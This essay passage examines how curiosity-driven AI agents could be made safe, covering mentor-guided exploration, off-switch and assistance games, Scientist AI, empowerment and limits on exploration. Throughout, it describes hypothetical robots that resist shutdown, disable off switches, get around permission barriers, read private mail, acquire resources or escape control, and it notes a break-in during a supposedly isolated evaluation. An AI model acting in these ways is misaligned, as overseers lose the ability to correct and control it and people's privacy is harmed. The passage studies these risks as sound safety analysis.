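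The theorem does not cover AIXI, because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the change never comes. On a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up, although the action might start giving 1 at the next step. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

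The theorem does not predict that a curious AI will destroy itself, mainly because no real AI system has to succeed in every computable world. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and knowing some physics would have been reason enough not to. A second reason is that real machines run for a limited time. The theorem is better understood as a warning to designers that an agent can meet a demanding mathematical standard of learning and still behave disastrously.

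Recent work has not removed the danger. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduced an agent called AIQI that does not model the world. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but it picks at random a fixed proportion of the time. Kim and Lee proved that designers can bring it as close to asymptotic optimality as they like. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers at the start include the correct prediction of its future rewards. This is a strong assumption because those rewards depend on how the agent will behave.

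AIQI's random choices alone will eventually destroy it if it keeps returning to situations where some sequence of actions would be fatal. Suppose it has four possible actions, chooses at random 10% of the time, and is three wrong moves from a cliff. Each time it is there, it has at least a 1 in 64,000 chance of making those three moves, so it will eventually fall if it keeps coming back.

### Learning from a mentor

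Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor might be a person or another machine that people already trust. Mentee works as follows:

1. It estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while.
2. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.
3. It updates its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves.
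4. The rest of the time, it chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward.

Mentee decides when to ask its mentor for help based on how much information it expects to gain. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot forever. If it starts with eight equally likely worlds, for example, it can gain only 3 bits about which one it is in. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls toward zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

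The experiment put an approximate version of Mentee, which can hand control to a mentor, on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. Other squares gave 1 point three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7% of its steps. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. But this was an easy test of safety, because few real mentors know the location of every danger.

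This method has a weaker guarantee. The proof shows only that Mentee will do as well as its mentor, although it may do better, as it did on the grid. If the mentor never tries an unfamiliar treatment, Mentee may never discover that the treatment works. Mentee may also choose a dangerous action because it has wrongly concluded from what it has seen that the action is harmless. Finally, the proof assumes that the mentor's way of behaving is among those Mentee considers, and people may be too inconsistent for that to be true.

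Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood. Parents let children explore where they might break an arm but not where they might break their necks, and hope the children will know which risks to avoid by the time they are on their own.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of worlds. The result concerns regret, the reward an agent has lost compared with a benchmark. Falling into a pit adds a lot of regret because the agent keeps losing reward for as long as it is stuck. The paper proves that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can keep both its regret and its number of requests growing more slowly than time. If requests grew with the square root of time, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million.

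The agent needs far fewer requests because it applies what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. This could make the method fail in practice, since two mushrooms can look almost identical when only one is poisonous.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent with no mentor. For each new input, the agent can either act, which may gain it up to 1 or lose it any amount, or abstain and get 0. The paper proposes that the agent abstain when an input looks too unfamiliar, which is almost the reverse of a novelty bonus. Under certain assumptions, the agent's average loss per decision then shrinks toward zero. But this guarantee is useful mainly when a few numbers are enough to describe each input, which rules out most camera images. The paper also proves that if every input is very different from anything the agent already knows to be safe, the agent cannot safely find out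 when acting would be worthwhile.

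## Can curiosity be directed or limited so that it serves people?

An agent can find out which actions are safe by asking a mentor for help. Designers could also build a machine that tries to find out what people want. Other proposals are to build a machine that understands the world without acting in it, to reward a machine for keeping people's options open, or to limit how much and where a machine explores.

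### Curiosity about what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. If the robot sees that she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her some, not to want coffee itself.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, but the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but can show the robot that she would like some of both. The robot can then make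 50 of each, worth 50.

The robot learns about her because this helps it earn the shared reward, so the designers do not have to make learning one of its goals. Its curiosity is instrumental, like that of the forager who cares only about berries.

The same team applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot has a plan and is unsure whether the person would like it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The robot has three choices:

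- If it acts immediately, it can expect 6 − 8, or −2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it tells her the plan and lets her decide, she will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. This is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

In general, if U is the plan's value to the person,

gain from asking = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

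In this example, asking is worth 6 points more than switching off, the next best choice, and 8 points more than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by asking a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the plan is good, asking is worth 9 points and acting without asking is worth 7. If it is certain, both are worth 10 and it has no reason to ask. If interrupting her also subtracted half a point, the robot would stop asking once it was more than 97.5% sure.

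People also make mistakes. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth 4.6 in the original example and is still the best choice. Once the robot is more than about 95% sure that its plan is good, though, it does better by ignoring her. Ignoring a person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that underestimated an adult's judgement would be dangerous.

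When the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, the gain has a simple form:

gain from asking = σ² × (how closely her decision follows the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The first term favours asking when the robot is very unsure and she is a good judge. But a robot that was as uncertain as possible couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more plans to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes.

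There is some evidence that the approach works outside such small examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, where it might have to help with any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But this does not test whether a powerful system would accept being switched off.

### When the robot stops asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If it could work out from the person's old letters whether she would like the plan, that would be worth 6 points, compared with 4.6 for asking someone who makes mistakes. The robot's curiosity about her would then give it a reason to escape her control.

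Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. A robot that foresees this may also resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning.

A defender can reply that a robot that knows what people want will do it, and will accept shutdown when that is best for them, but this depends on which possibilities the robot considers at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to study us because it is unsure which colour that is, but it is already certain about making paperclips, so nothing it learns will change that part of the plan.

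*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses another game to show that a programming error could have a similar effect. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the bad outcome at 54. The faulty robot chooses the risky plan and ignores any instruction to shut down. The 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the outcome is bad loses 2.5 points on average. This is more than the 2 points the robot can gain at best, so people would be better off without it.

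A switch that works regardless of what the robot believes solves this version of the problem. The person recommends the safe plan and orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But the faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way to do so. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

A correctly programmed robot may also resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't. For example, if a person orders a robot to stop work and leave a burning building, it may ignore her because it has seen that the fire is out. *The Oversight Game* cites a proof that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the robot knows what the person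 has observed and that she never requests a shutdown without need, and few real situations meet both.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot must represent its uncertainty about what people want to stay under the supervision of people who reason imperfectly. But the faulty robot in Carey's game was uncertain too, which shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

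Other assumptions have proved hard to remove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person and the robot both know the starting probability of each possible preference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change during the game, but only in a sequence fixed before it begins. The robot therefore can't influence what the person wants, whereas a real assistant might find it easier to change her wishes than to fulfil them.

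*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people may not rank every outcome on a single scale. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no ranking for the robot to discover. The robot can be uncertain about which ranking she has, but it can't consider the possibility that she has none.

It can still make sense to build robots that ask before doing something risky, but designers can't rely on asking alone. They also need an off switch that works even when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

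### Understanding without acting

A machine might also understand the world without pursuing any goals in it. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would produce theories that explain the data and estimate how likely each theory is. The other would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions.

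Suppose a factory wants to know whether a new solvent will damage its pipes. One theory has a 70% chance of being right and predicts a 1% risk of damage. Another has a 30% chance and predicts a 40% risk. The combined risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1%.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use such estimates to check the plans of other AI systems. If the factory's AI agent were not allowed to carry out any plan with more than a 5% risk of damage, the combined estimate would rule out using the solvent.

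Scientist AI does not need to be driven by curiosity. It would identify gaps in its knowledge and could calculate which experiment would best distinguish two theories, but a person would have to approve that experiment or any other action to fill those gaps. This would guard against a system that experiments on people out of curiosity.

However, its users could easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and connecting a program that carried out the answers. Its predictions could also affect the events they describe. If it predicted that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail, so training the system to be accurate might make it more likely to give such predictions. And its estimates would only be as good as its theories, so it could approve a dangerous plan if none of its theories covered the danger.

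### Keeping people's options open

A robot might be able to help someone without finding out exactly what she wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed a method called assistance via empowerment, in which an assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much she can influence what happens next.

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair can reach only two of the eight rooms in her house because boxes block the way to the others. If we count only the rooms she can choose between, her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a robot clears the boxes, it rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The robot can do this without knowing which room she wants to use, but it needs to know what she can do, since clearing a path too narrow for her wheelchair wouldn't increase her empowerment.

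This goal can also give the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. If being able to switch the robot off counts as a ninth option, her empowerment rises from 3 bits to about 3.2. But the robot values that option no more than access to a ninth room. If its help gives her many other options, it may decide that switching it off would leave her with fewer, and try to stop her.

The measure also ignores how good the options are. A robot could increase her empowerment by giving her a thousand television channels she will never watch. It might also discourage her from selling the house because she could not go back. But people often want to make choices that rule out others. Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer, for example when the boxes end up in a neighbour's doorway.

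The approach is most useful when a robot knows little about a person's goals and its help is easy to undo. As the robot learns what the person wants, it should give more weight to those wishes than to the number of options the person has.

### Setting limits

Designers can limit a machine's curiosity instead of redirecting it. One way is to reward curiosity only in training, as with the game-playing agent Never Give Up. Some exploratory habits may remain afterwards, and limiting the reward to training doesn't make the training itself safe. An agent that learns by breaking into computers must be trained in an environment it can't leave, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated.

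Designers can also limit the number of times an agent explores. If each press of a button carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, a limit of ten presses gives it about a 90% chance of surviving. But this doesn't limit the harm each attempt can do, so even one press is too many if the button releases a virus. Having the agent ask a mentor can help when the mentor recognises the danger.

Satiable goals limit how much an agent seeks to learn. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas has argued for giving AI systems several such goals at once, so that they balance the goals instead of pursuing one without limit. The homeostatic formula can do this. Suppose a robot's drive is the sum of its squared deficits, with a deficit of 5 for clean floors and 2 for new information. Reducing the first deficit by one unit earns 9 points (25 − 16), while reducing the second earns 3 (4 − 1), so the robot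 cleans first. Once it has learned enough for the day, learning more earns it no points.

A robot that needs only a limited amount of new information each day has no reason to dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator if a crossword would satisfy it. It could still do harm while getting that information. If the quickest way is to read someone's mail, it will have violated that person's privacy even if it stops afterwards. It might also guard its supply of new information, or keep checking that it has learned enough.

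Designers therefore also need to control where an agent may look. They can give it passwords only for the files it needs, or require permission before it opens others. This works without changing the agent's goals, but a curious agent, like Carey's faulty robot, may have an incentive to get around the barrier.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests changing the incentive as well. It proves that no single reward will make an agent meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every world where it can shut itself down or permanently replace its rewards with a very high one. It proposes giving the agent separate rewards in a strict order of importance, so that the agent compares plans on safety first and considers the task only when two plans are equally safe.

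If designers treated curiosity as part of the task, no amount of knowledge could make up for a loss of safety. But they would still have to define safety correctly. An error like the one in Carey's game would be especially damaging in the top-ranked reward, because no lower-ranked reward could outweigh it.

### Machines that keep learning

Some researchers want machines that go on exploring throughout their lives. In the Artificial Agency Program, Csaky makes curiosity the main force behind an AI system's development. After weighting each cost, his agent would earn

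reward = learning progress − costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering

The costs work like an exploration budget, since the agent has to decide whether another look is worth the resources. Csaky wants AI to extend what people can sense, understand and do, and says that greater ability is not enough if a system is hard to steer. But all four costs measure only the agent's use of resources. If reading someone's letters has a cost of 0.1 and yields 0.5 of learning progress, the agent will read them, because the formula doesn't include the harm to their owner.

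Csaky also expects curiosity to push the agent to expand its own abilities. If poor sensors or limited memory hold back its learning, it should try to get better sensors or more memory. He suggests that an agent aware of its limits might be most curious about what would happen if it removed them. This might make the agent more capable, but it also gives it a reason for the kind of resource acquisition that worried Omohundro. In Csaky's account, the agent stops expanding when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, so its restraint depends on designers weighting the drawbacks correctly. He accepts that giving machines human-like constraints does not make them safe.

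Robots that keep learning will learn things their designers did not foresee. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that some misalignment is therefore unavoidable and that designers should ask when it is acceptable. It compares the problem to building a playground. Children are curious and have little sense of danger, so some will fall, but builders can use soft ground and keep the climbing frames low.

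They do not mean that people should accept whatever risk is left. They set three conditions:

- The remaining risk must be limited. A small chance of a catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is small, while a frequent fault may be if it is easy to repair.
- Someone must be able to justify it publicly, including who bears the risk and whether they had any say.
- People must be able to reassess it. Hotter summers, for example, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

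Developers would first test a robot and make its appearance match its abilities, so that, for example, it didn't have eyes if it couldn't see. Experts would then decide where it could be used. Next it would work in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where staff would discover which learned behaviours were useful and phase out the others. This would produce an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that the robot could learn once it moved into people's homes.

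This is a sensible way to introduce a household robot, because people can see most of its mistakes and switch it off. It would be much less reassuring for a system that could hide what it had learned or do irreversible damage the first time it went wrong. Van Lier and colleagues exclude robots that set their own final goals and leave systems based on language models to future work. They also have not settled who would oversee the stages.

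A machine that chose its own interests would be harder to limit. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish the curiosity bonuses that engineers use from more authentic intrinsic motivation, in which an agent is interested in a task for its own sake or changes the task to make it more enjoyable. They think the bonuses can help language models try more ways of solving a problem. But an authentically motivated agent might prefer something useless or far from what people asked for, which could let it escape human control.

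Franceschelli and Musolesi offer this as a possibility, without evidence that any system has done it. The risk would depend on the agent's other goals and its abilities. A curious agent could lose interest in its work without resisting its owners.

### Which of these need a drive?

Most of these proposals need only curious behaviour, which an AI can show without having a curiosity drive. The robot in the off-switch game asks about the person's wishes because the answer helps it to serve her, and an assistant that keeps her options open studies her abilities for the same reason. Scientist AI can calculate which experiment would be useful. Budgets and permissions would restrain a curiosity drive, but they work just as well on an agent that searches for information only to finish a task.

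The best case for a drive is a robot that has to learn skills before anyone knows what they will be for. If a robot is sent to explore a distant moon, for example, its designers can't tell it which rocks will matter in ten years. Even then, the designers could reward curiosity while the robot practised on Earth and give it an instrumental reason to explore after launch, such as reporting anything its scientists would want to know about. The case is weaker for a household robot, which can ask its owner what matters.
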